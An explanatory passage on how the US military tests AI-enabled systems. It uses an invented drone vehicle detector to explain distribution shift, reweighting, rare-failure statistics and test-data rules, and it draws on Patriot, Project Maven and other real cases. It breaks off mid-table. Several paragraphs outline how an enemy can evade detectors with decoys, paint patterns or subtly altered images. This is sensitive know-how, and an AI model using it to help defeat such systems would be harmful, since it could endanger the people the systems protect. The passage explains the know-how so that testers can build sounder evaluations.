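# Military testing of AI and the gap between test and field conditions

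## How militaries test systems, and what changes with AI

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out whether a weapon, sensor or piece of software does what they need before units depend on it. Testers run the system under chosen conditions and compare what happened with what should have happened. A test never reproduces a war exactly. With an aircraft or an artillery piece, engineers can often estimate how much the difference matters because they know the physics. They usually cannot do this nearly as well with AI, because an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, which may poorly represent the place where soldiers end up using it.

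The United States has published more about how it tests military AI than other countries have, so most public information covers American practice. Other countries may test a great deal without publishing anything about it.

The American department in charge currently has two names. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order making "Department of War" a secondary title for the Department of Defense. Officials may use it in correspondence, public statements and other non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 to pass a defence bill that would put the new name into law, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (2026). Congress had not enacted the change by late October, when the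 department's spokesman was still urging it to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*. Both names refer to the same institution, as does "the Pentagon".

### One camera, from developer to unit

Suppose the US Army wants a small reconnaissance drone whose camera can pick out vehicles. This drone is invented, but the offices and procedures around it are real. Onboard software called the detector draws a box around each vehicle in the picture and labels it military or civilian. The drone carries no weapon, and a soldier watching the screen decides what to report. A contractor builds the detector by machine learning. Its engineers gather thousands of aerial photographs, and people mark and label each vehicle correctly. A training program then adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its answers closely match the labels. Engineers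 call the result a model. All the photographs come from one dry training range in summer.

Developmental testing comes first. Its purpose is to find faults and check that the system meets its specification while it is still being developed. Contractors and government testers both take part, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For the camera, they would run the model on labelled photographs not used in its training, then mount the camera on the drone and check whether vibration or a weak on-board processor makes the results less accurate.

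The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test plans to include scores such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets it finds. If 100 military vehicles cross the range and the detector raises 90 alarms, 81 of them correct, its precision is 81/90, or 90 per cent, and its recall is 81/100, or 81 per cent.

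Under the manual, the program manager, who is in charge of developing and buying the system, must get the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, plan how to update the model as missions change, and set the criteria that will trigger more testing once units have the system. The manager and the test organisations must also jointly set up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. Some of those data are kept hidden from the contractor and form the independent test dataset. A developer who has seen the test data can tune a model to do well on them, even without intending to cheat, and the score is then a poor measure of how the model will perform on new data.

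Operational testing checks whether the system can do its mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes it as a measure of what a system can accomplish when representative personnel use it in conditions as close as possible to combat. Soldiers from a reconnaissance unit, rather than engineers, fly the drone against a mock enemy column, perhaps at dusk and short of sleep, and testers check whether the unit finds the column in time to act. Under the manual, testers must also evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour soon enough to prevent harm to the mission. A detector that finds nearly every target can still fail operational testing if it puts too many boxes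 on the operator's screen.

Each service has its own agency for this work: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. The Army's command handles both developmental and operational testing, while the Air Force gives developmental testing to a separate organisation, the Air Force Test Center. For the drone, the Army command would plan and run the field trial and work with the trusted agent to pick test data that the contractor had not used for training.

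Two offices in the Pentagon oversee the people who do the testing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for operational testing, and the director's office (the Pentagon test office) must by law approve the operational test plans of every major acquisition program. The director is also senior adviser to the Secretary on operational testing and reports each year under a federal statute, most recently in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since moved to end public weapons testing reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025 and that staff cuts had reduced its capacity to oversee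 them. A cheap camera drone might well not be on that list, in which case the Army would make most of the judgements.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance on how to test AI and works with the two oversight offices on shared testing tools, but the manual does not assign it to run the drone's field trial. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering (CDAO, 2025).

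If the drone fails its operational test, it goes back to developmental testing. If it passes, the Army can begin fielding it, which means giving it to military units to use. In the Air Force, according to the National Academies study, commanders traditionally declare "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. They declare "full operational capability" when it can perform all its missions, sometimes several years later, and development and testing then end. The study's committee concluded that this sequence, which had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years, fails when testers apply it to AI.

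Slow weapons development is part of the problem, and AI did not cause it. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. It has urged the Defense Department to involve testers earlier and test in repeated cycles for every kind of system. But a contractor can retrain a small vehicle detector in days, so a process built around one large trial near the end of development is poorly suited to it.

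### Why learned software is harder to test

Armed forces have tested software for decades, and much of it follows rules that a programmer wrote. A vehicle detector built this way might count anything between four and twelve metres long, and warmer than the ground around it, as a vehicle. It would perform badly, but a tester could read the rule and work out where it would fail. For example, it would always miss a truck that had stood all night with a cold engine. Some rule-based programs are also called AI, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) considers them "just software" for testing purposes, with no need for special treatment.

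*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), by Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, explains that in ordinary software a person turns requirements into decision logic, whereas a learning algorithm derives the logic from patterns in data, and people find the result hard to interpret. A vision model may hold hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The Army can write "find military vehicles" in the specification, but nobody can go through the model line by line to check that it will. The model may have learned the outline of a tank, or it may have learned that military vehicles on the range where its training images were taken drive in columns and raise dust. Either could earn the same score on photographs from that range, but a model that relies on columns and dust would probably be of little use in a town.

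This also weakens the operating envelope, a tool testers have long relied on, which states the conditions and tasks a system is meant to be used for. An aircraft's envelope might specify a band of altitudes and speeds plus permitted weather. Performance mostly changes smoothly inside the envelope, so a tester who has flown at two altitudes can infer something about the altitudes between them. There are exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound, but testers can use physics to predict where they will occur. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that no comparable theory exists for many learned models. A small change in the input can sharply change the output, and the conditions that cause failures may be scattered throughout the envelope instead of concentrated at its edges. The drone's envelope might be "daylight, clear weather, below 400 metres" and still include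 some combination of sun angle and road surface at which the detector misses half the vehicles.

If the contractor adds 2,000 new photographs and retrains the detector, its parameters change and it may get worse at something it used to do well. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to allow for the fact that training repeatedly on identical data can produce different models, and that compressing a model to fit another device may affect its performance. Some systems also keep learning during use. A test result therefore applies to one version of the model on one kind of hardware, and testers have to find out how far it holds for the next version.

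The contrast with coded software can be exaggerated, since changing one line of an ordinary program can break another part of it, and rule-based systems also encounter unexpected conditions in the field. But a programmer can see which lines changed and reason about what they affect. With the learned detector, testers have to rely much more on trying it out, so choosing what to try it on becomes a much bigger part of the test.

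### Distribution shift

In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs and conditions developers used to train or test a system and those that occur in use. Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike those in the training data. Shift that develops over time after fielding is usually called drift. The National Academies committee called it "a certainty" that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Such a gap can make a test score unreliable in several ways, which the statistics of shift describe precisely. The drone example shows how the gap arises.

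When the unit takes the drone north in January, the vehicles and their correct labels stay the same, but the images now show snow-covered ground, low sun, and tracks where there used to be dust. A detector that had come to rely on dark shapes against pale brown earth may miss vehicles or draw boxes around bare rocks. In principle, the contractor can fix this with winter photographs, which any competent person can label.

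The armed trucks are a harder case. In the summer photographs, every pickup truck belonged to a farmer or a builder, so the label was always "civilian". Then the enemy starts mounting machine guns on pickups, or carrying weapons in them under a tarpaulin. The correct label has changed, though the images may look much the same. Training on more photographs with the old labels would only reinforce the mistake. Someone has to notice the change and relabel the data, and even that may not be enough when a tarpaulin hides the weapons, because the image doesn't show what the detector would need to tell the two kinds of truck apart. Software that flags unusual images would probably miss the problem too, since these images look ordinary.

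An enemy can also change the inputs to fool the detector. The simplest method is a decoy, such as an inflatable tank. The Department of Defense manual uses the word "evasion" for deliberate attempts to deceive an AI system into inaccurate results, and requires such attacks in live-fire testing, which assesses survivability and lethality. Decoys fooled human observers long before AI, but learned models have a further weakness. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe how an attacker can alter an image so slightly that it looks natural to a person but still makes a model misread it. This is easier to do to a digital file than to a real truck in changing light, so such laboratory results do not carry over directly to the battlefield.

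Unlike weather, an enemy who has captured a drone, or merely watched what it reacts to, will look for its detector's weak points. If the detector errs on one vehicle in a thousand because of a particular paint pattern, the enemy can paint every vehicle that way. The detector's average accuracy on ordinary pictures is then a poor guide to its performance in the field. Training it on the enemy's current decoys helps until the enemy builds different ones.

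The three kinds of change can happen at the same time. A unit that moves north in winter may encounter snow, armed pickups and white-painted decoys in the same week. If its AI system then misses a vehicle, the soldiers cannot tell from that miss alone which change caused it.

### Two meanings of verification

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system was built as specified, from validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. Verification of the drone might establish that the detector reaches the required recall on the agreed test data and processes the required number of frames per second. Validation would test whether a detector with those properties helps a reconnaissance unit find the enemy. A system can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if the specification covers only summer conditions, a detector that cannot detect targets in snow may still meet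 it.

Verification between states, in which one state confirms what another says about its systems or conduct, is separate from a military's testing of its own systems. In nuclear arms control, for example, inspectors from one country have counted another's missiles. For the drone, a foreign government might want to confirm that it carries no weapon, or that a soldier reviews each detection before anyone acts on it. The Army's testers can open the software, fly the drone again and ask the contractor for the training data. A foreign government normally has none of that access, and the Army has good reasons to refuse it, since knowing where the detector fails would show an adversary how to hide from it.

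## Why a good test score may not hold in the field

Suppose testers try the reconnaissance drone's detector on 1,000 military vehicles, 900 in clear desert and 100 in snow. It finds 855 in the desert and 60 in the snow, so its recall is 95 per cent in desert and 60 per cent in snow. Overall it finds 915 of the 1,000, and the testers report a recall of 91.5 per cent. A unit then takes the drone to a northern front, where 80 per cent of the vehicles stand in snow and 20 per cent on clear, dry ground like the desert's. There the detector will find about 67 per cent of them (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60). The detector hasn't changed, but the 91.5 per cent figure was correct only for a place where nine in ten vehicles stand in desert.

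### Correcting for a different mix

Testers who know the mix of field conditions in advance can predict the 67 per cent from the test results alone. They use a method called reweighting, which weights each result by its condition's share of the field divided by that condition's share of the test.

| Condition | Vehicles tested | Found | Share of test | Share of field | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
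| Clear desert | 900 | 855 | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Snow | 100 | 60 | 10% | 80% | 8 |

Each vehicle in snow now counts as eight, and each vehicle in the desert counts as less than a quarter of one. The weighted number of vehicles found is 190 in the desert and 480 in snow, for a total of 670 out of 1,000.

The corrected figure is less certain than the original. At 95 per cent confidence, the original 91.5 per cent has a margin of about 1.6 points either way, while the corrected 67 per cent has a margin of about 8, because it depends mostly on results from 100 vehicles. If the testers had split the same 1,000 trials evenly between desert and snow, the margin on the corrected figure would have been under 4 points. The correction also requires separate results for each condition and a forecast of the field mix. A planner who expects half the vehicles to be in snow will predict 77.5 per cent instead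 of 67, which is too high.

Reweighting also works only if snow in the test resembles snow in the field. If the testers photographed fresh snow at noon and the unit flies over dirty slush at dusk, the 60 per cent may be wrong, and changing the weights will not correct it.

The method cannot give a single figure for overall recall if a field condition was never tested. Suppose 30 per cent of the field vehicles are in fog, 50 per cent in snow and 20 per cent on dry ground, but the test included no fog. The weight for fog would be 30 divided by zero, which is undefined. Dry ground and snow together contribute 49 points to overall recall, and fog adds between 0 and 30, so overall recall lies between 49 and 79 per cent. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally about AI systems in use, with self-driving cars as its main case, that the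 conditions of a measurement are part of the claim and that anyone who extends the claim to other conditions needs more evidence.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some faults matter even when they are rare. Suppose the worst mistake the detector can make is to label an ambulance as a military vehicle, and testers see no such mistake in 300 trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. So the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't claim a much lower limit. For n clean trials, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n.

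If only three of the 300 clean trials took place in snow, the upper limit on the failure rate in snow is about 63 per cent. A detector that mislabelled that share of ambulances in snow would still label all three correctly one time in twenty. If four-fifths of the ambulances on a front are in snow, the 300 clean trials cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 50 per cent.

To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with video. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes, but if they all show one ambulance on one road, they count as little more than a single trial. For self-driving cars, Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions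 of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe accidents.

The arithmetic also applies to weapons without AI. The American THAAD missile-defence system hit all 12 targets in 10 flight tests between 2007 and 2015, and its maker, Lockheed Martin, advertised a 100 per cent success rate, according to *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO argues that the system has since struggled in combat. Even if all 12 intercepts were independent and war resembled the tests, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

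### The Ben-David bound

A theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 limits how badly a model can do when conditions change. With the test as the starting point and the field as the destination, the version in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) amounts to this:

error in the field ≤ error in the test + ½d + λ

The test error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong. The divergence, d, measures how different test and field conditions could look to models of this kind. Two models of the same design but with different internal numbers may disagree with each other at one rate on test pictures and at another on field pictures. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines d as the largest difference between these two rates that any such pair can produce. Ben-David's original definition doubles this difference,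 which is why the formula halves it. The term λ is the lowest combined error, test plus field, that any single model of this design could achieve.

For simplicity, this example treats the detector's miss rates as its error rates over all pictures, so its error is 8.5 per cent in the test and 33 per cent in the field. Two flexible models could agree on every desert picture and disagree on every snow picture. They would then disagree on 10 per cent of the test pictures and 80 per cent of the field pictures, so half of d is 70 points. If the best possible model has a combined error of 4 points, the bound on the field error is 8.5 + 70 + 4, or 82.5 per cent, compared with the true 33 per cent. The theorem holds, but a commander can conclude from it only that the drone will get at least 17.5 per cent of pictures right. If the test were all desert and the field all snow, half of d would be 100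 points and the bound would exceed 100 per cent.

Testers can seldom calculate even this much. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes that the divergence may be hard to estimate, because it requires a search for the worst case over every pair of models. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) discusses approximating it by training a separate classifier to tell test pictures from field pictures. But the classifier may separate the two sets easily because of a harmless difference, such as a slight tint from a new lens. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that estimating λ usually takes some labelled data from the new conditions. An army that has enough of this data can measure the detector's error on it directly, without the theorem.

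The formula is more useful for diagnosing what has gone wrong. Snow mainly raises d, and a model trained on winter pictures may cope. When armed pickups look like farmers' trucks, d may be close to zero because the pictures hardly change. But λ rises, because no model can give the same picture two different labels.

### An enemy who picks the conditions

Reweighting works for weather because the weather does not respond to the detector's weaknesses. But an enemy who learns that the detector is weak in snow can choose to move in snow, and so control the shares in the table. Overall recall can then be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent, and the enemy will try to bring it down to 60.

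Rare conditions widen the gap between test and field results. If one vehicle in a thousand has a certain paint pattern and the detector finds only 5 per cent of vehicles painted that way, the pattern lowers the average detection rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A test of 1,000 vehicles would include about one example, far too few to reveal the problem. If the enemy then paints every vehicle that way, the detector will find only 5 per cent of them. Calculations for rare failures also become unreliable when an enemy can cause the failures deliberately, because they assume that failures occur by chance.

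Judging every system by its worst condition would be too harsh, though, because the enemy has to discover the weakness and then spend money or time to exploit it. Paint is cheap, but an army that waits for snow may lose weeks. The unit may also have a thermal camera that detects the target despite its disguise. Instead of averaging over all conditions, which hides these differences, a tester can report recall separately for each condition and estimate how easily an opponent could bring that condition about.

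### Patriot in 2003

Some of the best-documented gaps between test and field involve software that people wrote by hand. Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer uses programmed criteria to classify radar tracks as aircraft or types of missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and hit at least eight.

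Patriot's record looks worse when its errors are counted per engagement than per flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American units, two of them against friendly aircraft, and calls that rate of 18 per cent unacceptable. By the measures used for the drone, Patriot had a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 82 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,500 flights. To show in advance that the rate would be lower than that, testers would have needed more than 61,000 flights in which Patriot never engaged a friendly aircraft, about one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

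The Board also found that the system's software, displays and procedures were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the computer, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very low rate of misclassification can produce almost as many false targets as real ones, so the system's alarms can become less precise even if the computer's criteria stay the same.

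The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the aircraft's descent fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat. It also found that the Tornado's identification transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The transponder answers a radar's coded query to show that an aircraft is friendly. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Several of these failures had to coincide, and a test that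 varied one condition at a time would probably have missed the combination.

According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but either way the crew had little chance to look for outside information.

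Commanders tried to prevent a second shootdown by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18. An engineer at the prime contractor had told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a track is easier to misidentify.

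Hawley's 2007 study reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the computer misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the fault, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test checked whether they could. The Defense Science Board also noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in the 1990s and so had an interest in being proved right, but the Board independently reached much the same view of the operators' role. When the Army later tested revised software meant to correct the problems, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 far too often.

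### The Air Force's missile detector

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first worked on data from one sensor, which viewed the scene at a slant and was searching for one surface-to-surface missile. It then worked on data from another, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", said Simpson, who blamed the training data.

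The 90 per cent figure was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a test score, although people often describe the result as a fall from 90 per cent to 25. Simpson said that the program had done well when conditions were perfect, but gave no figure for that, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them caused the drop. The published account also gives no number of trials. The result did not come from combat or a field deployment, although later reports have sometimes said it did.

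The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is still serious. A well-calibrated detector is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence. An operator who relied on this program's figure would expect one answer in ten to be wrong, but about three in four would be. A unit therefore cannot rely on a model's confidence to tell whether conditions have changed.

### Project Maven

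The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find people and objects in drone video with computer vision. The project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed units to use minimally tested systems in active wars, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from a book on the project. Cukor argued that AI would improve, and soldiers would learn to use it, only if it reached the battlefield before it was ready. The National Academies committee cited Maven as an example of AI that the Air Force added to systems already in service, outside its usual acquisition process.

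Accounts of the early results conflict. A week into the first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from Defense One. In Somalia, where the team sent its first algorithms, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help, but more than half its detections were still wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also raises 100 false alarms has a recall of 80 per cent, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong. Manson's description of the software fits this. Manson said in an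 interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything.

The most widely quoted figures came out in 2024, when Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven. As Katie Livingstone later reported for Air Force Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and the system about 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Livingstone's summary omits the number of images, whether people and software saw the same ones, and the mix of conditions. Without that mix, nobody can adjust the 60 per cent for conditions on a particular front. If a third of the images came from bad weather and the system scored 30 per cent on those, it must have scored 75 per cent on the rest, but a different mix would imply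 a different score in good weather.

Manson told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, Manson said, they failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and missed objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Pentagon then collected satellite pictures of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its vendors retrain the algorithms, and the scores began to recover.

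These numbers come from one journalist's interviews, not from a designed test. Kraus raises the possibility that people on the project sometimes gave Manson a selective picture. But insiders who wanted to make Maven look good would be unlikely to volunteer a score of 10 per cent, and the pattern matches the Pentagon data from 2024. The comparison with people also has a weakness. According to the interview, the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy at all, partly because for a long time it had no baseline for human performance.

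The Ukrainian episode gives Cukor's argument some support, since the pictures used to fix the algorithms came from the war itself. But the retraining took time, and as Manson pointed out, an army that wants AI to speed up its operations needs it most in the opening days. The United States was also supplying intelligence to Ukraine, not fighting, so other people suffered most of the harm from its early mistakes.

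### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent wars have produced few published figures on how well AI works, considering how much of it is in use. The best one from Ukraine is a manufacturer's estimate. Ihor Matviyuk is the director of Aero Center, which builds semi-autonomous drones for the front and leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator. He told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all still camouflaged. He gave no count of trials, but a company director has little reason to understate what such a product can do. He expected automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, when targets are not camouflaged. If he is right, the same software would look good or poor depending on what the enemy was doing.

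In 2023, Maven's developers began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels. Manson told The Wire China that they eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Its accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. Some drone boats carry only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. A test on clean images would not reveal this problem, and a second camera might do more to solve it than training on more pictures of destroyers.

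During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, officials publicised how many targets US forces had hit. The forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, with Maven in use, and Central Command later put the total above 12,000, as Manson told Hendrix. Those counts don't measure how accurately the software or the analysts had identified the targets.

One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. Livingstone's report cites CNN's sources, who said that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. It also cites former officials who blamed people, not AI. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, until a wall separated it from the rest sometime between 2013 and 2016. If those accounts are right, the error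 resembles the armed pickups in reverse. The building was still there, but its correct label had changed from military to civilian, and nobody had updated the record. A detector that identified every building in the picture perfectly would not have corrected that error.

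## How test data, simulations and trials are chosen

A test score holds only for conditions like those of the test, so it matters who picks the conditions and how. Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, sets the US Department of Defense's rules for choosing them in operational testing. The rules are mainly for supervised learning, in which a model, like the drone's detector, learns from examples that people have labelled. They do not apply to generative AI, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

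### Four datasets

A program that follows the manual keeps four sets of data apart.

| Dataset | What it is for | Where the examples come from | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers and government testers |
| Validation | Developers check progress and adjust settings | The same population as the training data | Developers and government testers |
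| Test | Both sides measure the finished model | Possibly the same population again | Developers and government testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance | Existing military scenarios, including out-of-distribution examples | Government testers and the trusted agent |

Suppose the drone's contractor has 10,000 labelled photographs. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent for testing, according to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing of AI, published in February 2025. If the contractor sets aside 2,000, it has 8,000 left for training and validation. It might split these into five groups of 1,600, train the detector on four groups, check it on the fifth, and repeat until it has used each group as the check. The results help engineers choose settings such as the number of layers in the model. They then train a final version on all 8,000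 photographs and score it on the 2,000 set aside for testing. "Validation" here means the check during training, not the engineering judgement that a system suits its purpose.

None of the 10,000 photographs may appear in the independent test dataset, but the rule does not exclude near-duplicates. If the testers take their pictures from the same flights as the contractor, the training and test data can contain video frames recorded a thirtieth of a second apart, and the detector can score well on a scene it has practically memorised. Testers can avoid this by reserving whole flights, or preferably whole locations, for the test data.

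The independent data must represent real operations and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. They must also mix examples like the training data with out-of-distribution ones, to show whether the model copes with changing conditions. For the drone, that could mean combining summer desert pictures with pictures of snow, fog and an unfamiliar model of truck, plus some frames garbled in transmission. The correct output is not always obvious. For a kind of vehicle absent from the training data, the testers need to decide before scoring whether the detector should draw a box or warn the operator that the identification is uncertain, and the manual has no rule for this.

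The manual never defines the "trusted agent" who helps the testers choose and withhold these data. The agent could be a government laboratory, another company or a single official, and no rule sets how independent of the program it must be. The manual also uses the term "test datasets" inconsistently. Developers and testers share them in one passage, but a later passage requires testers to withhold them. The later passage presumably means the independent data, but a careful program would state that in the contract.

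Hidden data also become less useful as they are reused. Suppose the contractor submits 20 versions of the detector, each with a true recall of 90 per cent, and the testers score all of them on the same 1,000 hidden vehicles. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 92 per cent by luck, and the contractor will want to deliver that one. Versions of one detector tend to miss the same vehicles, so luck would raise the best score by less in practice. Under the manual, testers enlarge the independent dataset over time, which helps because the chosen version was not selected for its score on the new examples.

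Synthetic pictures can fill gaps in any of the four datasets, and a contractor without winter photographs may well generate some. The guidebook warns that a model trained on synthetic pictures will work in the field only if they share the right patterns with real ones, and usually nobody knows in advance which patterns the model will use. It suggests using principal components analysis, a statistical method, to compare the main ways in which each set of pictures varies. If real winter pictures differ from one another mostly in the direction of the light, and generated ones mostly in the texture of the snow, something has gone wrong in the generator. Test plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic.

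### How much data is enough

Operational testers must define what counts as an adequate test, and the Department of Defense manual gives two example measures. Testers can compare the test data with the training data to gauge how diverse the test data are. They can also check which combinations of features occur in both the test data and the operational environment to gauge whether the test data are sufficient.

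According to the Department of Defense guidebook, if the test pictures are too much like the training pictures, the result does not apply to new conditions that the system will encounter. If they are too different, the model may fail without the testers learning anything useful. For example, testing a vehicle detector on X-ray images would reveal little about how well it works in winter. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the difference. One of them, "surprise adequacy", measures how unusual the model's internal response to a test picture is compared with its responses to the training pictures.

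Comparing test data with the operational environment is harder, because that environment has to be forecast. According to the guidebook, measures for this are generally lacking, and expert judgement will probably have to suffice until later tests produce results. Department policy requires programs to verify and validate their data and have them formally accredited, but as of February 2025 the department had not issued official guidance on how to do so.

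The manual contains no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of trials, a required recall, a required share of out-of-distribution examples or a limit on how similar test data can be to training data. This makes sense because a missile seeker and a tool that schedules aircraft maintenance need very different standards. But without any minimum standard, a program that is short of time can choose a small or easy dataset and still comply if whoever approves its test plan agrees.

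The Department of War does not appear to have tightened the rules since. Its list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries up to 10 July 2026 but still dates this manual to 9 December 2024 and records no change to it.

Testers also have to choose the right performance measure. The guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical-weapons alarm whose contractor is paid more for detecting a higher share of attacks. Training will then penalize missed attacks heavily and false alarms hardly at all, and soldiers may get an alarm that goes off too often to be usable. More test data would not solve this, because the contractor would still be optimizing for the wrong measure.

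### Sampling the operating envelope

Before choosing trials, testers have to describe the operating envelope as a set of conditions they can vary. In May 2024 the Pentagon's AI office published four frameworks for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model alone, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. The February 2025 guidebook summarises all four.

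People may overlook the conditions that most affect a model. A pilot would name light and weather, but a detector may be just as sensitive to how the radio link compresses the video. CDAO recommends asking subject experts, and it wants operational testers to prioritize unusual cases and conditions underrepresented in the training data.

Suppose the Army's testers settle on five conditions with three values each. Trying every combination would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 trials. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual lists, can reduce this number a great deal. Many faults appear whenever two particular conditions occur together, whatever the other conditions are, so testers can try to cover every pair instead of every full combination. There are 10 ways to pick two of the five conditions and nine pairs of values for each, which makes 90 pairs. A single trial covers 10 of them,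 and these 11 trials cover all 90:

| Trial | Ground | Light | Height | Camera angle | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Noon | 100 m | 90° | Parked |
| 2 | Desert | Dusk | 250 m | 60° | Under netting |
| 3 | Snow | Noon | 400 m | 60° | Moving |
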